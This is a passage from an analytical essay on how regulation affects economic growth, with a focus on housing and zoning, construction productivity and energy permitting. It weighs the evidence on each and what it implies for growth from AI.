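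Mismeasurement is a more convenient explanation for optimists. David's example is airline reservation desks that answer the phone all night, which helps customers but adds nothing to recorded output. Conversable Economist's *The US Productivity Slowdown After 2005* (2021) raises the possibility that official figures also miss some newer kinds of gains. But statisticians missed gains before 2005 too, so mismeasurement can explain the slowdown only if they began missing much more at about that time.

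A simpler explanation is that computers had limited uses. *The Solow Productivity Paradox* (Triplett 1999) reviews the usual explanations, starting with the point that computers were a small part of GDP and the capital stock. David quotes the economist Daniel Sichel's calculation that computer hardware and software earned about 1.6% of national income from 1987 to 1993. Their stock grew by roughly 16% a year, so they added about a quarter of a percentage point to annual output growth. David accepts the calculation but objects that it does not explain why total factor productivity growth collapsed. That objection is fair, but the collapse began in the late 1960s, before computers could have done much to prevent it.

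Limited uses would also explain why the surge was short, since a shop can adopt barcodes and automatic restocking only once. Conversable Economist points out that retailers and wholesalers reorganised in the late 1990s and early 2000s and then made only modest changes, while computer chip prices began to fall more slowly.

Adoption lags and limited uses together explain most of how computers affected economic growth. Regulation of the physical industries may have reduced the total gain, but it does not explain when the surge in growth came or why it ended. Limited uses are the explanation least likely to apply to AI, because AI can already do many kinds of work that older software could not. If regulation had been the main cause, the disappointing gains from computers would be a much stronger warning about AI. Because it was not, the claim that permits and lawsuits will hold back AI needs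 direct evidence from each industry.

### Estimates for the whole economy

Some economists have tried to skip the industries and measure the cost of all regulation at once. The best-known estimate comes from Bentley Coffey, Patrick McLaughlin and Pietro Peretto, who concluded in 2020 that the build-up of federal rules since 1980 had reduced American growth by about 0.8 percentage points a year. Had the rules stayed at their 1980 level, the economy would have been nearly 25% larger by 2012, a difference of about $4 trillion. (A gap of 25% after 32 years works out at closer to 0.7 points a year.)

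*Is regulation to blame for the decline in American entrepreneurship?* (Goldschlag and Tabarrok, 2018) describes RegData, a database that measures regulation by counting words. A program searches the Code of Federal Regulations, which contains every federal rule in force, and counts the terms "shall", "must", "may not", "prohibited" and "required". A second program, trained on official descriptions of industries and on regulatory notices that name the industries they affect, estimates how likely each passage is to concern a given industry. Multiplying the counts by these probabilities and adding up the results gives each industry a score for each year. Waste management scores more than ten times as high as courier services.

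Coffey and colleagues combined the scores with data on 22 industries from 1977 to 2012 to estimate how rules change investment, using a growth model in which firms become more productive by investing. They then reran the model with the scores frozen at their 1980 level. *Unsnarling the Red Tape* (Chaudhri, Korth and colleagues, 2026), which McLaughlin co-wrote, attributes most of the estimated loss to investment that firms did not make.

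A word count is flawed because it treats all restrictions alike. A "must" about record-keeping counts as much as a "must" that closes down an industry. The count also missed the rule that banned supersonic flight over the United States, because the rule began "No person may operate", which contains none of the five terms. McLaughlin (2026) reports that restrictions fell by 9,751, or 0.87%, in the first year of Donald Trump's second term. That implies about 1.1 million remained, but it doesn't show whether the government removed the ones that matter.

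The economist Menzie Chinn criticised the statistics in Econbrowser's *A Curiously Non-Quantitative Assessment of Deregulation Effects on Economic Growth*, after the White House had quoted an earlier draft with the same headline figure. Models of this type can be very sensitive to their assumptions. Chinn noted that actual GDP stayed within the model's margin of error for the first 28 years of the simulation and fell below it only when the financial crisis struck in 2008. He suspects that the gap reflects the model's failure to account for a recession rather than the effect of regulation.

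Goldschlag and Tabarrok used the same word counts to study why Americans start fewer businesses. New establishments fell from 13.7% of the total in 1980 to 11.7% just before the 2008 recession, while federal rules multiplied. But the decline was just as widespread in lightly regulated industries as in heavily regulated ones, and they found no significant link between regulation and the decline. The Mercatus Center, a research centre that generally favours less regulation, published a reply, *Regulation, Entrepreneurship, and Dynamism*, which argues that the result depends on how one measures entrepreneurship. The reply does find a link when it lets the effect of regulation vary between industries and over time. That may be more realistic, but it also makes it easier to find a pattern by chance.

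Studies of American states disagree even about the direction of the effect. McLaughlin and John Wong estimate that 10% more restrictions lower a state's annual growth by 0.37 percentage points, according to Pacific Legal Foundation's *The Impact of State-Level Regulatory Accumulation on Economic Growth* (2026). Because growth can also change how many rules a state writes, they use only the differences in regulation that a state's age predicts, on the theory that interest groups pile up rules over time. The method depends on the assumption, stated in Cicero Institute's *McLaughlin's "The Causal Effect of Regulations on Economic Growth"*, that age affects growth only through regulation. This is hard to believe, because the oldest states are on the east coast and differ from the younger ones in climate, industry and land prices, all of which have influenced where Americans move.

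Ash, Morelli and Vannoni (2020), in *More Laws, More Growth?*, found that more detailed state laws raised growth between 1965 and 2012. To separate cause from effect, they predicted each state's new laws from the topics it had legislated on before and how much other states were writing on those topics at the time. The benefit came mainly from clauses with conditions and exceptions, which tell businesses what will happen in different circumstances, and it was larger in states that had started with less detailed law. In a later version, Ash, Morelli and Vannoni (2022) found the same main result and ruled out changes in population and taxes as the explanation. They counted laws passed by legislatures, while McLaughlin and Wong counted regulations, so both findings could be right. Together they suggest that the amount of legal text is a poor measure of how much the law obstructs growth.

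Estimates of regulation's total dollar cost are even weaker evidence. A report for the National Association of Manufacturers put the cost of American regulation at $2.1 trillion. The Economic Policy Institute's *NAM's "Cost of Regulations" Estimate* attributes three quarters of that sum to a comparison between countries, which it rejects as completely unconvincing. Goldschlag and Tabarrok give a reason to distrust such comparisons. Starting a simple company cost 460% of annual income per person in the Dominican Republic and 0.5% in the United States. The effect of a barrier that large is a poor guide to the effect of adding another thousand pages of American federal rules.

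The figure of 0.8 points is therefore best read as a rough and probably high estimate of how much federal rules have slowed annual growth. Even if it is right, growth would have been about 2.8% a year without the extra rules, well short of the 4% that would count as economic transformation. But the estimate leaves out state and city zoning and licensing rules, which Dourado and other sceptics emphasise. It also describes an economy without powerful AI, where a bottleneck holds back less growth.

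### Benefits that GDP leaves out

These estimates measure how rules affect output, which differs from how they affect people's lives. When a power station has to install filters, its costs rise and its measured productivity falls. People downwind breathe cleaner air, but nobody pays for it, so it does not count as output. GDP may even fall slightly because fewer of them need hospital treatment. Some of the benefit does raise GDP, for instance when healthier people miss fewer days of work.

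The missing part can be very large. In 2011 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act would prevent about 230,000 early deaths in 2020, at a cost of about $65 billion that year. It valued the benefits at about $2 trillion, mostly by putting a price on the lives saved. The agency enforces the law it was assessing, but even if it overstated the benefits tenfold, they would still exceed the costs.

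Rules can also raise output by making people willing to buy. Goldschlag and Tabarrok suggest that health inspections help new restaurants by making diners more willing to try a place they don't know. Safety rules probably helped air travel grow in the same way.

Clean air and lives saved matter even to someone who only wants to forecast GDP, because they affect how long a barrier will last. Truckers' certificates had few defenders outside the industry, and Congress abolished them. Voters who believe that a rule protects their health or their neighbourhood will defend it even when economists show that it lowers output, and they will not stop just because AI makes the lost output larger.

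## Housing and construction

American cities divide their land into zones, and a zoning code sets the permitted use, maximum height, minimum plot size and often the number of parking spaces in each one. On much of the country's residential land, the code allows only one detached house per plot. An owner whose plans fit the code can sometimes build "by right", meaning that an official checks the drawings and must approve them. For larger projects, many cities require discretionary approval. A board or council votes after a public hearing and can refuse the project or demand fewer floors, even if the plans fit the code. Neighbours can then sue, often by arguing that the city's environmental review missed something. These hearings and lawsuits make it slow and risky to build as many homes as zoning allows.

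### The gap between price and building cost

Economists can't directly count the homes that zoning prevents, so they compare home prices with production costs. If builders could add homes freely, they would keep building until prices fell to roughly the cost of production, including an ordinary plot of land and a normal profit. Prices that stay far above that cost suggest that something is limiting construction. NBER's *The Supply Side of Housing Markets* describes the gap as a "zoning tax".

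*America's Housing Supply Problem* (Glaeser and Gyourko, 2025) compares the median home price in each census tract, an area of a few thousand people, with an estimate of what it costs to produce a house locally. The estimate takes the local cost of building an average-quality house of 2,000 square feet, assumes that land makes up a fifth of the combined cost of land and construction, and adds 17% for the builder's profit. For example, at $120 a square foot, construction costs $240,000, land brings the total to $300,000, and profit brings it to $351,000. The table gives the share of tracts where the median price is more than 20% above the estimated cost of production.

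| Metropolitan area | 1970 | 1990 | 2000 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 5% | 62% | 40% | 93% |
| Miami | 2% | 18% | 21% | 41% |
| Atlanta | 7% | 14% | 25% | 32% |
| Phoenix | 1% | 5% | 9% | 30% |
| Dallas | 3% | 9% | 11% | 24% |
| Detroit | 2% | 4% | 8% | 3% |

Los Angeles has been expensive for decades, but Miami, Atlanta, Phoenix and Dallas used to build enough homes to stay cheap and no longer do. Across the United States, the number of homes grew by 4% a year in the 1950s but only 0.64% a year in the 2010s. If it had grown as fast from 2000 to 2020 as it did from 1980 to 2000, the country would have 15 million more homes.

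Weak demand can't explain the slowdown in building, because prices rose at the same time. A shortage of land is also an unlikely cause in Phoenix, where open country surrounds the city and the median tract has fewer than 3.5 homes per acre. Higher building costs are a better rival explanation. They have risen by about 25% after inflation since the mid-2000s, and Glaeser and Gyourko think they could account for perhaps half of the national rise in prices since 2000. That share looks high, since prices rose 77%.

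The gap has other weaknesses as a measure of regulation. In Los Angeles, hills and the ocean would make land scarce whatever the rules were. Rents have also risen less than prices in many expensive markets, so part of the gap reflects what buyers will pay for an asset rather than a shortage of places to live. Glaeser and Gyourko find that the response of building to high prices weakened most in the areas with the strictest land-use rules. They call regulation "the most natural explanation" but don't prove it was the cause.

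*Supply Constraints do not Explain House Price and Quantity Growth* (Louie, Mondragon and Wieland, 2025) found that between 2000 and 2020, higher income growth in a city predicted the same growth in house prices, the number of homes and population, whether economists rated the city's housing supply as flexible or rigid. If regulation were the main difference between cities, those with flexible supply should have built more homes and had smaller price rises for the same income growth.

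The ratings may be flawed. Louie, Mondragon and colleagues (2026), in *Quality, Inequality and Understanding Housing Markets*, argue that a city has no single supply response, because the supply of homes responds differently at different levels of quality. Glaeser and Gyourko also distrust such estimates, since a place that becomes more attractive draws educated residents, who may then make permits harder to get. Comparisons between American cities therefore can't settle how much the rules matter, and places that changed their rules provide better evidence.

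### Why builders have become less productive

American construction workers produced about 40% less per head in 2020 than in 1970, according to Goolsbee and Syverson's *The Strange and Awful Path of Productivity in the U.S. Construction Sector* (2022). A 2025 Richmond Fed brief puts the fall at just over 30%. During the 1950s and much of the 1960s, productivity had grown faster in construction than in the whole economy. If construction productivity had risen by 1% a year after 1970 instead of falling by 1%, national productivity growth would have been about 0.18 percentage points a year higher, and Americans would now produce about 10% more.

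The size of the measured fall in construction productivity depends on the price index used. To estimate the industry's output, statisticians divide its revenue by an index of construction prices, which has risen 5.5% a year since 1970, compared with 3.4% for prices in general. With the general index, the decline disappears. Goolsbee and Syverson therefore counted houses. Builders of single-family homes completed 2.63 homes per employee in the early 1990s and 2.35 in the years to 2020. Houses also got bigger, and floor space per employee rose by about 0.5% a year, a quarter as fast as labour productivity in the whole economy. Floor space doesn't capture improvements in insulation and wiring, so productivity in home building has probably stagnated rather than collapsed.

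Regulation may be one reason construction productivity has stagnated. Too little investment doesn't explain it, because construction's capital stock has grown slightly faster than the economy's since 1950. D'Amico, Glaeser and colleagues argue in *Why has construction productivity stagnated?* (2023) that regulation limits productivity by keeping projects small. In their account, builders propose small developments because large ones are more likely to provoke objections. Firms stay small too, because a hundred sites with two houses each are harder to supervise than two sites with a hundred houses each. Small firms gain little from inventing better methods, because they have few houses on which to use them.

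D'Amico and colleagues extended the record of homes built per construction worker back to 1900 and used census data on individual firms. Homes per worker barely changed before the mid-1930s, rose steeply until about 1970, and then fell as land-use rules spread. By contrast, cars produced per employee rose from 4.8 in 1939 to around 25 by 2020, according to NBER's *The Stagnation of US Construction Productivity*. The biggest builders of the 1960s put up thousands of houses on sites of more than 5,000 acres, while the median site in a recent sample covered seven acres. Two fifths of workers who build new single-family homes are in firms with fewer than five employees, compared with 2% of manufacturing workers.

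Home builders with at least 500 employees complete four times as many homes per worker as those with fewer than 20. Part of this difference arises because productive firms grow larger, and because large builders often choose flat, open sites where they can repeat one design. If half of the difference is due to size itself, which is an assumption, American home building would be about 60% more productive with manufacturing's mix of firm sizes.

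The direct link to regulation is weaker. Revenue per construction worker is just over 5% lower under rules as strict as San Francisco's than under rules like Atlanta's. This comparison may understate the damage, because high prices inflate revenue in strict cities, and because any inventions that regulation discouraged are unavailable in Atlanta too. But construction productivity has also been weak abroad. Goolsbee and Syverson found that, across 29 countries with widely differing planning rules, output per construction worker fell in 16 between 1996 and 2019. That suggests that much of the problem lies in the work itself, which takes place outdoors and on a different site each time.

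### Output lost because workers cannot move

Expensive housing could also reduce output in other industries by keeping people away from the cities where they would produce most. Hsieh and Moretti (2019), in *Housing Constraints and Spatial Misallocation*, estimated that this effect lowered American growth by 36% between 1964 and 2009. In their model of 220 metropolitan areas, workers weigh wages against housing costs. Strict housing rules in places such as New York and the San Francisco Bay Area raise rents, so workers settle for less productive cities. In one simulation, loosening the rules in three productive cities raised GDP by 3.7%.

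The estimate became one of the most cited in the debate, but it has not held up well. In 2021 the economist Bryan Caplan found several large miscalculations, which Hsieh and Moretti confirmed, according to Bet On It's *Hsieh-Moretti on Housing Regulation*. Greaney (2026), a comment in the same journal under the same title, tried to replicate the 3.7% and found that the experiment would lower output. Errors in the computer code explained the discrepancy. The model's results also changed with the unit used to count people, an arbitrary choice that shouldn't matter. After Greaney corrected this, looser rules raised output, but by about a hundredth as much as the original paper claimed. Bet On It's *Hsieh replies to Greaney* reproduces a negative referee report in which Hsieh disputes the correction.

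An effect of a few hundredths of a percent seems too small. If 5% of workers moved to cities where they produced 20% more, output would rise by 1%. For output to rise by 3.7%, nearly a fifth of all workers would have to make such a move. A forecast could reasonably allow for a one-off gain of up to 1%, but it should not rely on the original 3.7% estimate.

### Auckland's rezoning

Auckland, New Zealand, is the best evidence of what happens when a city loosens its housing rules on a large scale. Parliament merged the region's separate councils in 2010, and in November 2016 the new council began to allow denser housing on about three quarters of its residential land. Permits for new homes rose from about 9,200 in 2015 to 21,000 in 2022.

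Some of Auckland's building boom would have happened without zoning reform. Greenaway-McGrevy (2025), in *Can zoning reform increase housing construction?*, estimated how much by comparing Auckland with a synthetic control, a weighted mix of other New Zealand regions whose past permits had moved like Auckland's. In 2021 Auckland issued 12.2 permits per thousand residents, compared with 5.9 in the synthetic version. Over seven years the difference was 52,200 permits, 46% of the total. When Greenaway-McGrevy repeated the procedure on 50 places as if each had reformed, none showed as large a break from its synthetic version.

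In *Can Zoning Reform Reduce Housing Costs?*, Greenaway-McGrevy and So (2024) used the same method for rents. They found that six years after the reform, rents would have been 28% higher without it, which means tenants were paying about 22% less.

*The Impact of Upzoning on Housing Construction in Auckland* (Greenaway-McGrevy and Phillips, 2023) compared rezoned and unchanged areas within the city and found about 21,800 extra permits in five years. In *The Auckland myth*, published by Fresh Economic Thinking, the economists Cameron Murray and Tim Helm called the building boom a myth. The study left out permits from a separate programme that had allowed denser building since 2013, and when Murray and Helm added them back, they saw no break in the trend in 2016. They also showed that replacing the study's straight-line trend with a curve cut the estimate to about 4,500 extra permits, and they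 pointed to a similar boom in Wellington, which they said had not rezoned.

In *Dispelling myths*, Donovan and Maltman (2024) replied that Murray and Helm had counted all the missing permits as belonging to rezoned areas, when many did not. Wellington is also a poor comparison, because zoning reforms affected it in the same period. Outside Auckland, Wellington and earthquake-hit Canterbury, permits per person stayed fairly stable while Auckland's surged. Murray and Helm had asked for a comparison between Auckland as a whole and similar cities. The synthetic control provides one, but Helm has since dismissed its results too.

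The critics are right that permits overstate the number of homes added, because builders often demolish an old house first. They calculate that Auckland has recently gained only 69 homes for every 100 permits. At that rate, the 52,200 permits would mean about 36,000 more homes, or 7% of the number standing in 2016. A 22% fall in rents seems too large for that increase. Among fast-growing American cities, Glaeser and Gyourko found that 10% more homes were associated with prices only about 4% lower. The evidence for an effect on building is therefore much stronger than the evidence for an effect on rents.

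Zoning reforms smaller than Auckland's have mostly added little housing. Greenaway-McGrevy's review covers studies of Chicago, where denser zoning near stations produced no extra building, and Zurich, where a 10% increase in permitted capacity led to 1.2% more housing after five years. Rezoning only a few streets raises the price of the plots there, and their owners can wait to sell. Auckland allowed so many owners to build that developers had a choice of sites.

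### California's new laws

California passed two major housing laws in 2025. Assembly Bill 130, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in June, exempts most housing on previously developed urban land from the state's environmental review if it fits local plans. Senate Bill 79, which he signed in October, overrides local zoning near major public transport stops in the state's large urban counties and allows up to nine storeys next to the busiest stations. Senate Bill 79 took effect in July 2026.

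Apartment blocks usually take two years or more to finance and build, so neither law can have added many finished homes by December 2026. California's earlier reforms had mixed results. From 2016 the state required cities to approve small second homes in back gardens without a hearing, and permits for them rose from about a thousand a year to more than 20,000 by 2022. A 2021 law let owners split a plot and build up to four homes where zoning had allowed one. Few owners have used it, partly because an owner who splits a plot must promise to live there for three years.

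Courts can also undo a reform. Minneapolis decided in 2018 to allow three homes on every residential plot. Opponents sued under Minnesota's environmental law, and a judge halted the plan in 2023. The city could resume it only after the state legislature changed the law a year later. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis had found no statistically significant rise in permits for multi-family buildings by 2022.

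### What AI and robots could change

AI can already draft floor plans, estimate quantities of materials and check drawings against a building code. After the fires of January 2025, California offered Los Angeles software that does these checks, so that owners could correct mistakes before an official saw the plans. This saves weeks where officials must approve any project that meets the rules, but much less time where a council has to vote, and opponents can use AI to write objections.

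The possible savings are larger on the building site. Labour accounts for about 42% of construction revenue in Goolsbee and Syverson's figures, so robots that halved labour costs would make building about a fifth cheaper if the robots cost nothing. Dourado doubts that such methods will be profitable, and the record so far supports him. Katerra, an American company that raised about $2 billion to build homes largely in factories, went bankrupt in 2021. Factories need large, steady orders, which small sites rarely provide. A general-purpose robot that could move between small sites would depend less on scale, so past failures are weak evidence of what it could do.

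Who benefits from cheaper construction depends on zoning. On the edge of Dallas, where many homes sell for about what they cost to produce, lower costs would lead builders to put up more homes, and prices would fall. Suppose a home in Los Angeles costs $400,000 to build and sells for $900,000. If robots cut the building cost by $80,000 but the city allows no more homes than before, buyers will still pay $900,000, and developers will bid up the price of land by $80,000. The economy still gains because the workers no longer needed can do something else, but no extra homes are built. While permitted density is fixed, AI can increase the number of homes only by making more distant land convenient to live on.

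### Estate agents' commissions

The rules on estate agents' commissions have changed since Dourado wrote, which provides a test of his other housing example. In March 2024 the National Association of Realtors, the main American trade body for estate agents, agreed to pay $418 million to settle lawsuits over commissions. Sellers had usually paid both agents, and their listings had to include an offer of payment to the buyer's agent. Since August 2024 listings may not advertise such offers, and buyers must sign an agreement about their agent's fee before they tour a home.

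Commissions have hardly changed. The brokerage Redfin put the average for a buyer's agent at about 2.4% of the price both when the new rules began and in mid-2025. Dourado was right that technology would not easily break agents' hold on the market. But the rule at issue in the case came from a trade association, not a legislature, and removing it made little difference, so habit and fear of losing a sale probably matter more than law. The amount at stake is also modest, since Americans pay roughly $100 billion a year in commissions, about a third of 1% of GDP.

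### How much is legal, and how long it will last

Law and politics probably account for about two thirds of the shortage of homes in expensive American cities. Building permits in Auckland doubled when the rules changed, and other explanations fit a city like Phoenix less well. The share of construction's weak productivity due to law and politics is more plausibly a quarter, with a range from a tenth to a half, because productivity is also weak in countries with very different rules. These fractions are estimates based on judgement.

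Even a large reform would add little to national growth at first, because almost all of next year's homes already exist. Auckland's reform added about 1% to its housing stock each year. The same increase across the United States would raise GDP growth by roughly 0.12 percentage points, since real estate is about 12% of the economy. Closing a quarter of construction's productivity gap would add less than another 0.1 percentage points. Both effects would be larger if AI made other goods cheap and housing took a larger share of spending.

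The delay is likely to last another 10 to 20 years in most cities where housing is expensive. Auckland adopted new zoning six years after its councils merged, and permits took five more years to double. Most of these cities have not begun the same process, and one that began today would reach that point in about 2037.

American housing rules are slowly loosening. California, Oregon, Washington and Maine acted against single-family zoning between 2019 and 2023, and state legislatures are overruling the local councils that neighbours find easiest to influence. Sunbelt suburbs are tightening their rules, if Glaeser and Gyourko are right about why building there has slowed. Data centres also now compete with housing for some sites. There is perhaps a three in four chance that American rules will allow more housing in 2036 than they do today, but a change as broad as Auckland's is unlikely in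 most large cities by then.

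## Power plants, transmission lines and other energy projects

A power line or a wind farm often needs approval from more public bodies than an apartment block. A county decides whether its zoning allows the project, a state commission may have to rule that the public needs it, and a federal agency must approve it if it crosses federal land, fills protected wetlands or uses federal loans. A new power station must also wait for the regional grid operator to let it connect.

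Federal approval triggers an environmental review under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA). The law requires the agency to study and publish a project's effects before it decides, but does not forbid harmful projects. About 95% of federal decisions fall into exempt categories, and fewer than 1% need the fullest review, an environmental impact statement, according to *Breaking the NEPA Litigation Doom Loop* (2026), a proposal from IFP, a Washington think tank that wants faster permits. That group includes most pipelines, long transmission lines and other very large projects.

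### A power line from Iowa to Wisconsin

The Cardinal-Hickory Creek line runs about 100 miles between Dubuque County, Iowa, and the Madison, Wisconsin, area. The regional grid operator added it to its plan in 2011, and 161 renewable energy projects depended on it to reach the grid.

The line needed a federal environmental review because a co-owner wanted federal financing and the route crossed a wildlife refuge on the Mississippi. The review began only in October 2016, after the owners had spent years working on the design and possible routes. Federal agencies approved the line in January 2020, just over three years later. Wisconsin's utility commission had approved it in September 2019, 17 months after the owners applied, and Iowa's approved it in May 2020.

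Conservation groups sued in federal court in early 2021. A judge stopped work on the river crossing that November, and an appeals court overturned the decision in July 2023. A second suit stopped work on the crossing again for several weeks in the spring of 2024. The line began carrying power in September 2024, 13 years after the grid operator chose it.

The lawsuits probably caused little of the delay, although they got most of the attention. Crews built the rest of the line while the crossing was in court, and the owners had planned to finish at the end of 2023, so the suits delayed completion by about nine months. Federal and state reviews took three and a half years. Design, land purchases and construction took much of the remaining time, although some of the design work was preparation for the reviews.

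American companies completed 55 miles of new high-voltage transmission line in 2023 and 322 miles in 2024, compared with about 1,700 miles a year in the early 2010s, according to the consultancy Grid Strategies. The best explanation for the fall is that utilities moved their spending to local lines, which need fewer approvals and which they can build without competing for the work. Environmental law can't explain it, because it did not become much stricter in that decade. Long lines also require agreement on who pays, and a state that a line only crosses has little reason to approve it.

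### How long each stage takes

| Stage | Typical duration |
|---|---|
| Full federal environmental review | Just over 2 years in 2024, down from an average of 4.5 years in 2010–2018 |
| State approval of a power line | 1 to 2 years |
| Grid connection, from request to operation | About 4.5 years, and more than 8 in parts of the mid-Atlantic |
| Lawsuit, from federal approval to final ruling | Nearly 2 years |
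| Construction | 1 to 2 years for a solar farm, 2 to 4 for a long power line |

The stages overlap, so the total is less than their sum. The grid figures come from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a federal research centre, as reported in Joule Post's *BAAJA Permitting Reform Becomes Law and Cuts NEPA Lawsuits to 150 Days* (2026). The White House still gives 4.5 years as the average length of a review for an energy project, but that matches the older average. Congress set a two-year limit for full reviews in 2023, and reviews had already begun to get shorter.

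New power plants now often wait longest for a grid connection. The grid operator has to model whether each plant would overload nearby lines, and then charges the developer for any upgrades. If one developer drops out, the operator may have to recalculate the costs for others. At the end of 2024, plants and batteries with a combined capacity of 2,290 gigawatts (GW) were waiting, nearly twice the capacity of all the country's existing power plants. Most of that capacity will never be built, whatever the law says, because developers file several speculative requests and keep the best. Of the capacity that applied between 2000 and 2019, only about 13% was running by the end of 2024. The queue is partly a legal barrier, since federal rules set the order of the studies and determine who pays, but changing those rules would not add capacity to lines that are already full.

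Local opposition is harder to see in such figures because it often ends a project early. Wind and solar developers surveyed by the Berkeley laboratory reported cancelling about a third of the projects for which they had sought local or state permission over the previous five years, and delays of six months or more on another half. They named local zoning, grid connection and community opposition as the main reasons. Developers have an interest in blaming others, but the legal record supports their claim about zoning. Researchers at Columbia University counted at least 459 counties and towns with severe restrictions on renewable energy at the end of 2024.

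### How many projects end up in court

In *NEPA Litigation Over Large Energy and Transportation Infrastructure Projects* (2023), Michael Bennon and Devon Wilson of Stanford University followed 355 projects that completed a full federal review between 2010 and 2018. Opponents sued over 28% of the energy projects. The rate was 31% for transmission lines, 50% for pipelines and nearly two thirds for solar farms. A 2025 study by Resources for the Future, a research institute, put the rate at nearly a third for solar and about half for wind. The solar and wind rates are unreliable because only a few dozen of these projects went through full review. David Adelman, a law professor at the University of Texas, found that fewer than 5% of the wind and solar projects built between 2010 and 2021 needed a full review.

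The government usually wins in court. By IFP's count, agencies win about 80% of cases over full reviews. The Breakthrough Institute, which favours nuclear power and faster permitting, examined 387 appeals decided from 2013 to 2022 and found that agencies won 71% of those about energy projects.

There is less agreement about how long lawsuits delay projects. The Breakthrough Institute put the average at 3.9 years for energy projects, but that covers only cases that reached an appeals court, and developers can often build while a case continues, as they did in Wisconsin. Resources for the Future found that projects challenged in court took 53 months to start operating, compared with 38 months for the others. The suits probably don't explain all of that 15-month gap, because opponents tend to challenge large projects in sensitive places. Even if they did, a one-in-three chance of a 15-month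 delay would add only five months to the average solar project with a full review.

Averages understate the harm to investors, who don't know in advance which projects will face long delays. At a required return of 10%, a 15-month delay reduces a project's value by 11%, even if the developer has not yet spent anything. The threat of a lawsuit also leads agencies to write longer reviews, so some of the delay caused by litigation is counted as review time.

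A power line can lose its permit in court even after it starts operating. Dominion Energy switched on a 7.76-mile line across the James River in Virginia in February 2019, after more than seven years of permitting. Three days later, a federal appeals court cancelled the permit for 17 towers already standing in the river, ruling that the Army Corps of Engineers should have studied the project's effects more fully. The line supplied 600,000 people. A lower court let it keep running during the new study, but IFP notes that another judge could have decided differently.

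### Why nuclear power became expensive

Nuclear power is the strongest example of a technology that law and politics held back. American utilities ordered reactors by the dozen around 1970, then cancelled more than a hundred. Opponents fought plants in court and at licensing hearings. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ordered changes to plants already partly built.

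Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus collected the costs of 349 reactors in seven countries for *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (2016). They measured cost per unit of capacity, adjusted for inflation and excluding interest.

| Country | Start of construction | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1967 to 1972 | Nearly tripled |
| France | Early 1970s to about 1990 | Rose by roughly 50–100% |
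| South Korea | Early 1970s to 2008 | Fell by about half |

The American reactors in the table were all completed before the Three Mile Island accident, so the changes that followed it can't explain this rise. Reactors still under construction in 1979, which Lovering and her colleagues treat as a separate group, cost even more. South Korea is the most useful comparison because it adapted an American design and based many of its safety rules on American ones. Its single state-owned utility built the same models repeatedly, often several on one site. If safety standards alone made reactors unaffordable, Korean costs should have risen too.

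Critics including Jonathan Koomey and Arnulf Grubler objected to leaving out interest, which makes slow projects look too cheap. At a rate of 8%, interest adds about 22% to the cost of a plant if spending is spread evenly over five years, and 51% if it is spread over ten. They also distrusted the Korean figures, which came from the utility and were not independently audited. Both objections are fair. Including interest makes the American record look worse and widens the contrast with countries that built quickly. The doubts about the Korean figures weaken the best example of falling costs, especially since investigators found in 2012 and 2013 that Korean suppliers had forged safety certificates for parts. Korea's later plant in the United Arab Emirates still cost much less per unit of capacity than recent American and European reactors.

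In *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design* (2020), Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues calculated how much components such as the reactor vessel, concrete, engineering and site supervision added to American nuclear construction costs between 1976 and 1987. More than half of the rise came from "soft" costs such as supervision and engineering services. Later plants of the same design also cost more than the first. The researchers linked roughly 30% of the increase to stricter safety requirements, but the true share could be higher, because inspections and rule changes also keep engineers and supervisors on site for longer. Workers on recent plants completed some tasks up to 13 times more slowly than the industry expected.

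The two newest American reactors, units 3 and 4 of the Vogtle plant in Georgia, fit this account. The NRC took about four years to license them, from 2008 to 2012. Construction lasted until 2023 for unit 3 and 2024 for unit 4, seven years longer than planned, and the total cost rose from about $14 billion to about $35 billion. The builder had started with an incomplete design, and few American workers or suppliers had built a reactor before. France had similar trouble, even though nuclear power had much more political support there. Its Flamanville 3 reactor took 17 years to build and cost about four times the original estimate.

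Law and politics therefore explain perhaps 40% of the rise in American nuclear costs, including the indirect effects. But they and the other causes reinforced each other. Rules that changed during construction delayed plants, the delays led utilities to cancel other plants, and the cancellations scattered the workers who could have learned to build faster. Repealing the rules would not bring back that experience quickly. AI could help with some of the engineering and supervision, which cost more than the reactor hardware.

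### Solar power and batteries

Cheap solar panels have spread quickly under the same federal environmental laws. Solar farms and batteries made up about four fifths of the new generating capacity that American developers planned to add in 2024. These projects can usually avoid federal land and can be built at any size, so a developer who meets resistance in one county can try another.

Large solar farms on Texas's main grid grew from about 2 GW at the end of 2019 to around 30 GW five years later, and battery capacity grew from almost nothing to about 10 GW. The state requires no general permit for a solar or wind farm, counties have little power over land use, and nearly all the land is private. The grid operator also connects a plant after studying only the local lines, but the plant must cut its output when lines farther away are full. Elsewhere, a developer may have to pay for upgrades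 to distant lines before connecting.

Texas also has plenty of sun, cheap land and rapidly growing demand, so light rules are only part of the reason. California has some of the country's slowest permitting, but its battery capacity grew from under 1 GW in 2019 to more than 13 GW by late 2024 because the state ordered utilities to buy storage. A battery site covers a few acres and can go next to an existing substation, so permitting limits batteries far less than it limits power lines.

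China installed 277 GW of solar capacity in 2024, about seven times as much as the United States, although it generates only a little over twice as much electricity. State companies plan and build the long transmission lines that carry the power east, and courts rarely stop them. China also has cheap state finance and makes most of the world's solar panels, which would help it under any permitting system. China still faces some political barriers to building. For example, the government stopped approving inland nuclear plants after the Fukushima accident in 2011.

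### Seven County and the nuclear regulator

In May 2025, the Supreme Court made environmental reviews easier to defend in court. *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* concerned an 88-mile railway in Utah that would carry crude oil. A lower court had rejected the railway's environmental review, which ran to thousands of pages, partly because the agency had not fully studied the effects of the extra drilling and refining. All eight justices who took part ruled for the railway. The Court told judges to give agencies "substantial deference" on the scope and detail of a review, and held that this one could leave out those effects.

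The Court also suggested that judges should not cancel a permit over a flawed review unless a better review might have led the agency to refuse the project. IFP points out that this remark does not bind lower courts. It also does not address temporary orders that stop work before a judge decides the case.

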